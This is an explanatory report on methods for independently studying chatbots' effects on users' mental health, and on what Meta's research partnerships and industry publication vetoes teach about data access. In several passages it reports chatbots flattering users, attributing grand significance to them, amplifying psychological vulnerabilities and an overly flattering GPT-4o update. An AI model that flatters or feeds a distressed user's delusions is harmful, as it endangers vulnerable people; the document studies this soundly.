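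These reports illustrate selection bias, an error that arises when people's chance of entering a sample depends on what the researchers want to measure. Social isolation appears in about 31% of the 95 reports from users, but in about 84% of the 90 from other people. Relatives may notice withdrawal that the user doesn't, or they may write in only when a case is severe. The combined figure, 56.8%, depends partly on who filled in the form. If 150 of the 185 reports had come from relatives and friends, it would have been about 74%, even if the users' experiences had been the same.

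Causes are also hard to identify from a sample that includes only harmed people. In the Stanford-led study, chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages. Such messages could plausibly cause grandiose delusions, but they may also be common in the conversations of heavy users who remain well. Researchers would need logs from both groups to find out. Moore and colleagues accept that many of the behaviours they recorded also occur in conversations without delusions, and Morrin and colleagues say that their survey can establish neither prevalence nor cause.

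### Logs from a paid panel

Researchers can avoid recruiting people on the basis of harm by buying logs from a data panel, a group of people paid to share their data. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) used a panel run by the firm Measure Protocol, which supplied more than 1.1 million prompts that 2,626 Americans sent to ChatGPT and Gemini between July and October 2025.

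The researchers work for Stripe Partners, a consultancy, and studied when people struggle to understand a chatbot's answers about money or health. They did not measure loneliness, dependence or any other psychosocial outcome. But a team could use the same kind of panel to estimate how often people discuss personal troubles with ChatGPT and compare the result with OpenAI's figure. The two figures would not match exactly, because people willing to sell their chat histories may be unusually relaxed about privacy or have less to hide.

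The panel is still small for studying rare harms. It is about as large as the group of chatbot users in the Pew survey, so at OpenAI's rates it too would include only a handful of people in crisis. People in crisis may also be especially likely to leave a panel or stop sharing data.

### Chatbots that researchers control

None of the studies based on logs can separate a chatbot's effects from people's reasons for using it. A randomised trial can, and researchers can conduct one without the company's cooperation if they run the chatbot themselves.

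The largest trial of this kind comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the University of Oxford. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, used Llama-3.1-70B, a model that Meta lets others download and modify. Rather than tell the model to be friendly, they changed its internal calculations. In simplified form:

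new internal state = original internal state + λ × v

The steering vector v is a pattern of numbers associated with seeking a relationship, for example by joking, simulating emotion or taking an interest in the user. The researchers set λ at five levels from −1, which made the model cold and formal, to +1, which made it very warm. They first checked with 297 people that changing λ altered the model's manner as intended without making it incoherent.

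In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional topics or politics, and whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation and returned a month later. The researchers preregistered the trial. In the four-week group, 89% of people completed it, compared with fewer than 40% in the OpenAI–MIT trial.

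At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was only four points. Relationship-seeking versions made people about six points sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. Much of that increase came in the final week, so it may partly reflect that participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot when the study ended. Memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot.

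Because participants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that a warmer manner increased attachment in the trial. It is weaker evidence about people who choose a companion and talk to it every night for a year. The model also lacked features of a commercial app, such as notifications. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that the typical 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as their version would be at λ = 0.28. So the range they studied covers how commercial models tend to behave, at least on their test prompts.

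Researchers can also build a chatbot on a commercial model, as Chu and colleagues did with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They gave it memory and had 110 people talk to it weekly for four weeks. Over time, it asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions. When the distress came from within, such as self-doubt, it increasingly set boundaries or referred people elsewhere. The study was not a randomised comparison, and the chatbot wasn't ChatGPT, which has its own instructions and safety features. But it shows that a model's responses can change across conversations, which a test of single messages would miss.

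### Scripted messages about distress

Audits need no participants. Researchers write messages that a distressed person might send, give the same messages to several models and score the replies. An audit of 810 conversations, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, found that chatbots often amplified psychological vulnerabilities, according to GMJ News' *AI Chatbots Show Persistent Safety Risks in Mental Health Support, Study Finds* (2026).

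A larger comparison of models comes from Scale AI, a company that makes training data and tests for AI developers. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the user's messages and edited a language model's drafts of the criteria for a good reply. The median model met 71.4% of these criteria, weighted by importance, and the best met 88.4%.

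Models were better at recognising a crisis than at acting on it. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one recommended step for getting the person help, such as naming a particular service. But only 5.5% of those incomplete responses offered no route to human help at any point in the conversation.

Audits are easy to repeat, and Scale AI has published half of its conversations along with the scoring criteria. Anyone who suspects favouritism can rerun that half. This matters because the three highest-scoring models were all from Meta's Muse family, and Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025.

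But the scripted user sends the same next message whatever the chatbot says, and nearly all of the longer conversations had only three user messages. Scale AI also tested the models directly instead of through the apps that people use, so the results don't reflect protections such as ChatGPT's rerouting of sensitive conversations to safer models. An audit can show that a model replies poorly to a particular message, but not how often real users send such a message or what happens to them afterwards.

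### Terms, missing records and cost

Some companion apps have no research interface through which approved academics can request data. Zhang and colleagues had to write a browser extension so that people could export their Character.AI conversations, which probably put off people less comfortable with computers. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, instead used a program to copy Character.AI's public pages in bulk. They collected descriptions of 5.76 million characters but no conversations, so they could study only what the creators wanted the characters to do. Character.AI has since discontinued the site map that the team used to find the characters.

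Logs that users can export also often lack important information. Moore and colleagues couldn't identify the model used by nine of their 19 participants. Zhang and colleagues had conversations spanning more than two years but no record of how Character.AI had changed its product or moderation rules during that time.

Companies' terms of service add legal uncertainty. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025. Anthropic prohibited building systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek restricted passing a chatbot off as human, which some psychology experiments do. The researchers also concluded that the terms would rule out studies that bypass a chatbot's safety guardrails.

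These rules could affect even researchers who never test a chatbot, because many use commercial models to label the logs they collect. Davidson and colleagues did not interview researchers or show that a company had enforced its terms against a study. A study of suicidal users might well qualify for Anthropic's safety exception, but a university lawyer may not want to rely on that. Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would clearly permit such work under ethical oversight.

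Cost limits how far anyone can expand these methods. Payments to participants in the Character.AI study totaled about $9,300. If one in five survey respondents again agreed to donate, recruiting the 143,000 donors needed to study psychosis or mania would require about $5.7 million in payments at the same rates, not counting staff or computing. Even then, the people most affected might be the least likely to take part.

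### Where the findings agree with the companies'

Independent and company-linked studies rarely measure exactly the same thing, but some of their results are comparable. Both find that emotional use is a small part of what most people do with general-purpose chatbots. In a survey before the UK trial, 33% of participants said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. These figures are consistent with the low shares of personal messages and conversations that OpenAI and Anthropic reported, because someone who asks for emotional support once a week may ask about work or recipes every day.

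Across the trials, using a chatbot for a few weeks also did little for people's general well-being. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health after four weeks. This makes it more likely that participants in the OpenAI–MIT trial, who became less lonely on average, would have done so without a chatbot.

The results on attachment are less consistent. Both the UK trial and Microsoft's smaller study found that attachment to AI can grow over several weeks, while the revised OpenAI–MIT paper found no significant effect of voice or conversation type on dependence. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the UK researchers varied the chatbot's warmth much more than the OpenAI–MIT team, which didn't measure dependence until after a week of use.

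Findings on heavy use conflict more clearly. In the OpenAI–MIT trial, people who used ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, but in the Character.AI survey, more intensive users had higher well-being. This may be partly because the survey's intensity scale counts pride in using chatbots as well as hours of use. People who feel proud of a habit are probably happier with it than people who feel ashamed. Among donors, whose companionship use the team measured from their logs, the link between intensity and well-being disappeared.

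Anthropic and the UK researchers both found reasons to distrust users' immediate approval. Claude's users gave higher ratings to conversations that had the potential to distort their beliefs or values, and participants in the UK trial gradually lost interest in the chatbots they had at first found most engaging. One team had access to a company's traffic and the other controlled the chatbot, so the same flaw is unlikely to explain both results.

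### The April 2025 update

None of these methods can show how a change to a product affected all its users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it later admitted had made the model too flattering. The same month, it let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations. Most of the 86 Human Line reports that include a date for the start of the harm put it between April and September 2025.

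The timing is consistent with the update or the new memory feature harming people, but there are other explanations. ChatGPT was gaining users quickly, so the number of people in crisis would have risen even if the risk to each user had stayed the same. News stories about chatbot delusions appeared that summer and may have led people to connect a crisis with their chatbot use. The survey opened in August, so respondents would have remembered events from the preceding months more easily than earlier ones.

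OpenAI could test these explanations by calculating the weekly share of accounts with signs of delusion before and after each change. If it gave the update to some users earlier than others, it could compare the two groups over the same days, which would control for both news coverage and the growth in users. Outside researchers can't make that comparison from donated logs, because they don't know which accounts received which version or when.

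## What happened when social media and game companies shared data with academics?

In 2020 Facebook (now Meta) changed what randomly chosen users saw on Facebook and Instagram so that its own researchers and a team of academics could study the effects on users' politics. Outsiders cannot make this kind of randomized comparison with ChatGPT. The partnership is unusually well documented because its terms are public and an independent observer followed the work.

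Professors Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side. The founders of Social Science One, an earlier initiative for sharing Facebook data, had recommended them to Meta, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Stroud and Tucker then chose 15 colleagues, and Meta could not veto their choices.

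### Who controlled what

Meta put $20 million into the project, according to CJR's *Meta let researchers study whether it stokes polarization. The results were polarizing* (2023). The academics took none of it, not even money for student assistants. Tucker told the reporter Kurt Wagner (2020) that this "was crucial to our independence".

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, describes the other terms. Each paper had a few core authors, all academics, who had the final say in disagreements over the analysis plan or the text. The team preregistered every paper. Meta reviewed the designs for legal, privacy and feasibility problems before anyone analysed data. It also had the right to review each paper before publication, but could request changes only to protect confidential or personal information. It requested none to the advertising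 paper.

The academics never held the raw data. Meta's researchers wrote the code that turned platform records into tables, and the academics checked it. They could inspect samples by screen sharing and, where possible, rerun analyses on de-identified data inside Meta's secure research environment. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, ran the questionnaires.

This arrangement protected participants' privacy but made some mistakes impossible to repair. In the advertising study, a processing error attached the wrong ad information to the Instagram participants' records. By the time the team noticed, it had cut the links between records and accounts, so it could recover the right information for only 13% of those participants. The error affected the description of which ads people saw, but not the experimental results.

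Meta also declined to release time spent in minutes, which it treats as sensitive business information, so the paper reports each person's use relative to the average. Readers can see that one person used Facebook twice as much as another, but not whether that meant 20 minutes a day or two hours. A study of chatbot dependence would lose one of its most important measurements under the same rule.

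### Large changes to the feed, little change in attitudes

The first four papers appeared in July 2023, two years later than planned. Three of them reported experiments from the last months of 2020, around the presidential election.

Andrew Guess of Princeton led the best-known experiment with Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan of Stanford. It covered more than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number on Instagram. Some kept the usual feed, ordered by an algorithm, and others got a feed with the newest posts first.

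*First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023) describes a three-month comparison of the platforms' usual feed with a chronological one. People with the usual feed spent 73% more time on the platforms each day than the average US user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. On Facebook, the chronological feed increased content from untrustworthy sources by 68.8% and reduced uncivil posts by 43%. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

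Another experiment removed reshared posts. This cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6% and political news by more than half. Participants ended up knowing less about the news but were no less polarized.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a third experiment, which studied 23,377 Facebook users. The researchers reduced the share of content from politically like-minded sources from 53.7% to 36.2% and found no detectable effect on eight preregistered measures of attitudes. They could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, about enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to the 55th.

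A later study paid more than 35,000 people to leave Facebook or Instagram before the election, some for six weeks and a control group for one. Leaving had almost no effect on polarization. It may have lowered support for Donald Trump, but whether that result counts as significant depends on the statistical method. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) points out that the 2.6% fall in votes for Trump had a p-value of 0.015, which would normally count as significant. After a correction for the number of outcomes tested, the p-value was 0.076, which did not count as significant. The paper contrasts this with earlier Meta research that reported benefits to well-being at a looser threshold of 0.1. The correction was reasonable, but readers comparing Meta's research on benefits with its research on harms should check that both were held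 to the same standard.

These are good experiments on a narrow question. They show what happened when adults who had used the platforms for years got a different feed for three months or took a break of several weeks during a bitter election. Cunningham, a former Facebook data scientist, argues in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* that the experiments were too small. David Garcia of the University of Konstanz raised a problem that more participants would not solve. He told *The Atlantic* that polarization is a collective phenomenon. If a platform makes a whole society angrier, a person whose feed is changed still lives in that angrier society.

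### Independence by permission

Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who did not work for Meta, served as the project's observer. He attended about 350 online meetings and conducted 41 interviews. In *Science*, he judged the studies rigorous, carefully checked, transparent and ethical, but concluded that the project was not a model for the future because the academics had "independence by permission".

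In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), Wagner explained that the academics had control over their papers, but Meta decided what they could study. Some of them wanted to create new feed features and test whether these reduced polarization, and Meta refused. Officially, it could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons, but a company can call almost any engineering work impractical if it doesn't want to do it.

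The academics also had to know what to ask for. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta said no. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that they could have used a different kind of network data, which another group on the project had. Wagner could not tell whether Meta's staff had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. But he saw Meta's researchers give advice on methods freely, and the academics made the final choice.

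Meta also influenced the order of publication. Its researchers expected the feed experiments to show the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those papers first. The recommendation was defensible, because the experiments were the quickest to analyse and the easiest to place in a leading journal, and the academics agreed to it. As a result, the first headlines said that Facebook had not polarized America, and a broader paper on how information moved through the platform came out later.

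Wagner doubted that other teams could follow the rule against taking Meta's money. The American professors could get research assistants and a public relations firm through their universities, but researchers in many countries could not afford to work for years without company funding.

### What Meta told the public

*Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, by Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the first papers. Clegg wrote that the experiments added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarization. He also said the outside researchers had full operational and intellectual independence, while Wagner credited them with less.

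Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out. Stroud and Tucker objected strongly, and the company waited. Stroud later said the papers' conclusions did not support all of Clegg's claims and that his was "not the statement we would make", according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views*.

The word "alone" makes Clegg's sentence hard to disprove and not very informative, since few serious critics think that Facebook alone divided the country. His summary left out the experiments' short duration and unusual timing, which the papers listed as possible reasons for finding so little. A representative of *Science* also went too far, writing to Meta that the findings suggested its algorithms were an important part of what keeps people divided. One of the papers showed that conservatives and liberals saw very different political news,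 but none of the experiments showed that changing the feed made people less divided.

The pattern repeated in 2024, when Meta said that the study of people who left its platforms again showed little impact on key attitudes. *The Politics of Social Media Research* (Hendrix and Barrett, 2024) recounts that Matthew Gentzkow, one of the study's lead researchers, said it could not show whether social media had caused polarization over a decade. The academics had the final say over what went into their papers, but not over what Meta wrote on its blog.

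### Sixty-three emergency changes

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (*Science*, September 2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues criticized the chronological feed experiment. Around the 2020 election, Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the Facebook feed to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi and colleagues noticed that these changes overlapped with the experiment and that the experiment's paper did not report them. The control group was supposed to show what Facebook's usual algorithm did, but for part of the experiment it had an emergency version.

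Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect from separate data on views of news links. From November 3, the share of views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24%. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. (This is the same gap as the 68.8% increase above, with the chronological feed as the baseline.)

A rough calculation shows how much of the gap the emergency changes might explain. Set the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content at 100, so that the algorithmic feed's share is 59.1. If the emergency changes had lowered that share by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm's share would have been:

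59.1 ÷ 0.76 = 77.8

The ordinary algorithm would then have shown people 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, about half the reported difference. But the drop began on November 3, so it covered only 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the changes had no effect on the other 40 days, the figure becomes:

59.1 ÷ (40/91 + 0.76 × 51/91) = 68.3

That is a 32% difference. On either assumption, the ordinary algorithm still did better than the chronological feed, but by less than the paper suggested.

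Both figures are uncertain. They depend on the assumption that the emergency changes did not affect the chronological feed. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently, one by outlets' ratings for factual reporting and the other by sources' records of posting misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues compared periods before and after the changes without a control group, so other events could have raised or lowered their estimate.

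The dispute has less bearing on the findings about political attitudes. The experiment still shows that switching people from the feed Facebook used that autumn to a chronological one had little effect on their political opinions. Nobody tested whether switching them from the ordinary feed would have had a larger effect.

The original authors replied that their results had always been a comparison with the algorithm in use at the time, that the paper had warned a different algorithm might give different results, and that their overall conclusions stood. They agreed that readers should not apply the findings to other periods. Malhotra had said much the same a year before the criticism appeared, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*. But warning readers that algorithms differ is much less useful than telling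 them that this one had changed halfway through the experiment.

Facebook had announced that it was changing its feed, and Platformer mentioned the emergency measures when the first papers came out, so "secret" is too strong a word for the changes, though Bak-Coleman and colleagues use it. Wagner told the editor of *Science* that the researchers had not discussed the matter widely, while Meta said it had been forthcoming, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Still, the public does not know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did.

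Meta had an obvious reason for the measures, unrelated to the study. The episode is still worrying, because preregistration committed the researchers to a plan but left Meta free to change the product they were studying. Repeating the experiment would not solve this. According to Fabio Giglietto's summary, *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, the political scientist Kevin Munger argues that platforms change too quickly for anyone to replicate such studies. Chatbots may change even faster than social media platforms.

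### Social Science One and the missing users

Bagchi and colleagues could check the experiment because they also had Facebook data from Social Science One, a project that academics and Facebook launched in 2018. The launch came soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained millions of users' data through an academic's app. Facebook promised researchers a large dataset on the web links people shared, but they waited almost two years for it, and the project's biggest funders gave up.

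Much of the delay concerned privacy. Facebook eventually used differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to each published count so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is in the data:

published count = true count + random noise

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2,000 views. It would hardly matter for a link with a million views, but it could make a link with 500 views appear to have thousands, or a negative number. Errors partly cancel out when averaged, so the noise in the average across 1,000 links would have a standard deviation of about 63 views (2,000 ÷ √1,000).

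Noise can also hide relationships. If a researcher uses noisy view counts to predict something else, the estimated slope shrinks on average to:

true slope × variance of true counts ÷ (variance of true counts + variance of noise)

When the added noise has the same variance as the true data, the relationship looks half as strong as it is. Researchers can correct for this if they know how much noise the company added, and Facebook published that information. The main loss was in precision, which made the data poor for studying small groups and obscure links.

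The data also had a far worse problem, which Facebook had not noticed. In September 2021, after researchers had already written papers with the data, the company admitted that it left out about half of its US users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe the missing people as users with identified political preferences. Facebook said the opposite at the time, that the data included only people whose political leanings it could identify. Those who remained were probably more interested in politics than the average user, so a study would have overestimated how much political news Americans saw. Researchers who did not know that users were missing could not correct for this.

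Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, found the error by comparing the dataset with a report that Facebook had published on its most-viewed posts. The two did not match. There is no sign that Facebook omitted the users deliberately, but it had given assurances about the data without catching the mistake. Giglietto caught it only because the company happened to have published overlapping figures. If a developer shared chat logs with a single team and published nothing else, outsiders could not make such a comparison.

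### Instagram data without the posts

Meta's next project was more relevant to psychosocial outcomes. In 2024 the company began working with the Center for Open Science, a US non-profit that promotes transparent research, to share Instagram data for studies of young people's well-being. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that four labs were to receive data about teenage users.

The pilot uses registered reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and agrees to publish the study regardless of its results. This protects against selective publication better than preregistration does, because neither the journal nor the company can easily suppress an unwelcome result. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that a company could first analyse its data privately and then support only the studies whose results it expects to like. They do not show that Meta did this, but readers of the finished papers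 could not rule it out.

The labs are also not allowed to request the specific content that teenagers saw, engaged with or shared. They can study whether teenagers who spend longer on Instagram feel worse, but not whether posts about dieting are the cause. Meta's own researchers, however, have measured exposure to such posts. Under the same limit, researchers studying chatbots would receive the length and time of each conversation but not the text.

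So far, the pilot has produced little evidence relative to the attention it has received. Bak-Coleman and colleagues still described it as ongoing in October 2025, and the restriction on content will apply to any findings.

### Losing access

Facebook also acted against researchers who collected their own data. In New York University's Ad Observatory project, volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them. This form of data donation let the team check Facebook's public archive of political ads for gaps. Facebook told the university to stop in October 2020 and disabled the researchers' accounts in August 2021. (Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Facebook sued the project, but the company did not go to court.) Facebook said it was protecting privacy under an order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The agency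 replied that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research.

Closing the accounts also cut the team off from CrowdTangle, a Meta tool that showed how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. A dispute over one way of collecting data had therefore ended the researchers' access to another, which gives anyone who relies on a company's official tools good reason to hesitate before collecting data independently.

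Three years later, on August 14, 2024, Meta shut down CrowdTangle for everyone else as well, less than three months before the US presidential election. It offered a replacement, the Meta Content Library, but academics and campaigners protested in an open letter that the new tool did less and was open to fewer people. The European Commission was already investigating the decision.

Official access can also distort results while it lasts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that platforms' terms typically require researchers to delete any post the company has removed. There are sound privacy reasons for this, but the remaining data will understate how much harmful material people saw.

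### Play records from game publishers

Researchers at the University of Oxford had a simpler arrangement with video game companies. The publishers supplied records of how long people had played. The researchers surveyed the players and analyzed the data, and the companies had no say in the analysis.

The first study was *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being* (2021), by Niklas Johannes, Matti Vuorre and Andrew Przybylski. Electronic Arts and Nintendo of America provided records for players of two games, *Plants vs. Zombies: Battle for Neighborville* and *Animal Crossing: New Horizons*. Among 3,274 players, those who had played more reported slightly higher well-being. This correlation was weak evidence that playing had improved their well-being.

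A larger study followed in 2022, *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being*, by Vuorre, Johannes, Kristoffer Magnusson and Przybylski. Seven publishers supplied six weeks of records for 38,935 players, who answered questions about their well-being up to three times. The researchers could now compare players with themselves, testing whether they felt better or worse after a fortnight of playing more than usual. On average the effect was close to zero. The team estimated that a typical player would have to play about ten hours a day more than usual to notice a difference.

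The later study weakened the earlier, more flattering result, which is a good sign. But it doesn't show how the publishers would have reacted to bad news, since a finding of no effect also suited them. The design was also limited because the players were volunteers and each publisher's records covered only one of the games they might be playing. The team did publish its data and code, so anyone can look for a small group whose play was out of control, which the average could hide.

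### What better contracts could fix

The four arrangements gave researchers different things:

| Project | Data the academics could use | Limits on the questions | Company's power over papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Science One | Counts for web links, with added noise | Only what the dataset could answer | Review to protect confidential or personal information |
| Meta 2020 election project | Results and de-identified data, mostly through Meta's staff and systems | Legal, privacy or feasibility objections | Review to protect confidential or personal information |
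| Instagram pilot | Data about teenage users | No specific posts | Journal agrees to publish before results are known |
| Oxford game studies | Individual play records, linked to surveys | Only games from willing publishers | None |

Social Science One and the election project both barred the company from vetoing publication. Facebook said in 2020 that it had signed the same contract with the election researchers as with others who used its data. Yet Social Science One gave researchers a late and faulty dataset, while the election project produced careful experiments in leading journals. A ban on company vetoes is worth having, but it evidently does not explain why the results differed. For the election project, Meta spent $20 million and assigned its own researchers to prepare the data for years.

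"Confidential" needs a tighter definition than Meta's agreement gave it. Game publishers shared how many hours customers played, while Meta would not release the equivalent figure, minutes of use. Before a chatbot study begins, its contract could list the measurements researchers may publish, including time spent using the product.

To address the emergency changes, Meta could also have agreed by contract to give the academics a dated list of every significant change to the feed during the experiment, even if it had to withhold some details until later. A chatbot developer could do the same for model updates, system prompts and safety rules. It could still change the product during the study, as it should if it discovered a danger to users.

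Missing data are harder to deal with. Facebook could have signed a contract promising Social Science One a complete dataset and still delivered half of one, because it did not know about the error. To catch such an error, someone outside the company has to be able to compare the extract with the original records or with an independent source. A contract can also oblige a company to answer researchers' questions, but researchers may not know what to ask for, so they would also need a full description of what the company records.

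Agreements between companies and researchers also don't cover studies that the company decides not to support. Meta kept most of its promises to the election researchers, then told the computer scientist Jonathan Stray that it had no plans to allow another round of election research in 2024. Unless a law gives researchers a right to data, as European law now does in some cases, a company can end a partnership by not agreeing to another study.

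## Who decides whether a finding is published?

A company that supports a study may be able to keep the results from the public. Whether it can depends largely on a few sentences in the contract, which the two sides normally sign before either knows what the results will be.

The mildest review clauses give the company a fixed period, such as 30 days, to check a manuscript for personal or confidential information. The contract for the 2020 election studies limited Meta's review to the same purpose. Other contracts let the company comment on the whole paper. If the comments are only advice, the researchers can correct any mistakes the company finds and ignore the rest, but if they must comply, the company can in effect rewrite the conclusions. Some companies can also delay publication. A 60-day delay to file a patent does little damage, but a delay with no end date can last until the product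 has changed and the result no longer matters. A company with a veto can stop the paper altogether.

A contract can give a sponsor a veto over publication without calling it a veto. *Safety and efficacy of intradiscal nucleus pulposus allograft versus sham*, the plan for a trial of donated tissue injected into painful spinal discs, makes all the data the sponsor's exclusive property and forbids investigators to publish without the sponsor's written consent. The sponsor intends to publish within a year of the trial's end, but it can decide not to. *PrImary decompressive Craniectomy in AneurySmal Subarachnoid hemOrrhage (PICASSO) trial*, the plan for a trial of skull surgery after a brain haemorrhage, has a milder rule. It requires everyone involved to agree before publication, but it rules out any veto and says that nobody may refuse "without good reason".

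### Betty Dong's thyroid trial

In 1987 Flint Laboratories, which made the thyroid drug Synthroid, approached Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), about comparing it with three competitors. Synthroid dominated a market worth $600 million a year, partly because its maker claimed that other versions of the same hormone were not equivalent. Dong had recently published a letter that favoured Synthroid and one other brand over generic versions, and both sides expected Synthroid to win. This account comes from *Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997), an editorial in JAMA, the medical journal that eventually published the trial. Rennie was not a detached observer, since he was a deputy editor at JAMA and also worked at UCSF.

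The company paid $250,000 for the work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Firm Suppressed Test Data for Years, Doctors Say* (1997). Dong's team gave 22 women with underactive thyroids each of the four products in random order, for at least six weeks at a time, without knowing who was taking which. By the end of 1990, the team had found that all four products met the general criteria for equivalence set by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. They calculated that switching patients from Synthroid to the other products might save $356 million a year.

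Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years attacking the study. It listed scores of supposed flaws, although its own staff had inspected the work about three times a year and raised only small problems. It also complained to the university's chancellor and several department heads. Two university investigations found only minor, easily corrected faults.

Dong's team sent the paper to JAMA in April 1994. Five experts reviewed it, the journal accepted it, and the editors scheduled it for January 25, 1995. On January 13, Dong withdrew it. She had signed a contract in 1988 under which the data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from the company.

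The University of California had a policy against such terms. The policy allowed a sponsor 30 days to comment and another 60 if someone needed to file a patent application. But until 1993 the university did not generally require a central office to review these contracts, and Dong had assumed the clause was routine. One university lawyer had told her it was unlikely to cause trouble, but a later one said the university would not defend her team if Boots sued.

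Boots was for sale at the time, and the German chemical company BASF bought it in March 1995 for $1.4 billion. That July, company employees published their own analysis of Dong's data in a journal where one of them was an associate editor. They did not acknowledge the people who had done the study, and they concluded that the products were not therapeutically equivalent. The veto hid a result and also left the company's interpretation of the trial as the only published one for almost two years.

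The *Wall Street Journal* exposed the dispute in April 1996. In November the FDA told Knoll, the BASF subsidiary that now sold Synthroid, that it had promoted the drug illegally, and noted that the company had not disclosed Dong's results. Knoll agreed that month to stop blocking the paper. JAMA published it in April 1997 with its content unchanged, alongside a letter of apology from the company.

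Knoll's president, Carter Eckert, had said that he stopped a flawed study that would have put millions of patients at risk. The dispute did involve a real scientific question. Rennie concedes that average levels of thyrotropin, a hormone that doctors use to monitor treatment, were similar across the products but individual patients' levels differed, which might matter to someone switching. The trial also had only 22 participants, which limited what it could show. But the contract let the company decide whether the study was published at all, when it could have raised these points in a letter to the journal, as it eventually did.

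The veto delayed publication by about 27 months, from January 1995 to April 1997. More than three years had already passed between the results and the submission to JAMA, and the team spent much of that time answering the company's objections. A right to comment that has no deadline can evidently delay a paper for as long as a veto can.

UCSF researchers had a stronger contract in a later dispute. In September 2000, Immune Response took legal action against the university for $7 million after investigators published negative findings about the company's experimental AIDS vaccine. The investigators had refused to let the company insert its own statistical analyses into the paper. The university argued that the contract allowed them to publish, and the case ended after the university filed a counterclaim. But the company had still been able to withhold some of the data. A chatbot developer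 could do this more easily, since it usually holds all of the data from the start.

### How often companies keep control

Dong's case was extreme, but the clause was not unusual. The best evidence comes from protocols, the detailed plans that researchers submit to ethics committees before a trial. In *Constraints on publication rights in industry-initiated clinical trials* (2006), Gøtzsche and colleagues examined 44 protocols that committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved in 1994 and 1995. In 22 of them, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. Another 18 had other constraints, for a total of 40 (91%). None of the published papers mentioned the sponsor's ownership of the data or its right of approval. Constraints also appeared in 41 of a second set of 44 protocols, from 2004.

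The researchers had used Danish protocols because they could not access British ones. A drug industry association responded to the paper by publicly attacking the researchers' integrity and then formally accusing them of scientific misconduct, as Gornall (2009) describes in *Industry attack on academics*.

In *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (2016), Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues studied 647 protocols for trials with industry involvement, which six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned a publication agreement, and 393 of those gave the company the right to veto a manuscript or at least review it. That is 86% of the protocols that mentioned an agreement and 61% of all 647. (The paper's discussion section mistakenly applies the 86% to all 647.) The wording was often so ambiguous that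 the researchersQ counted vetoes and rights of review together, so the study doesn't show how common vetoes were.

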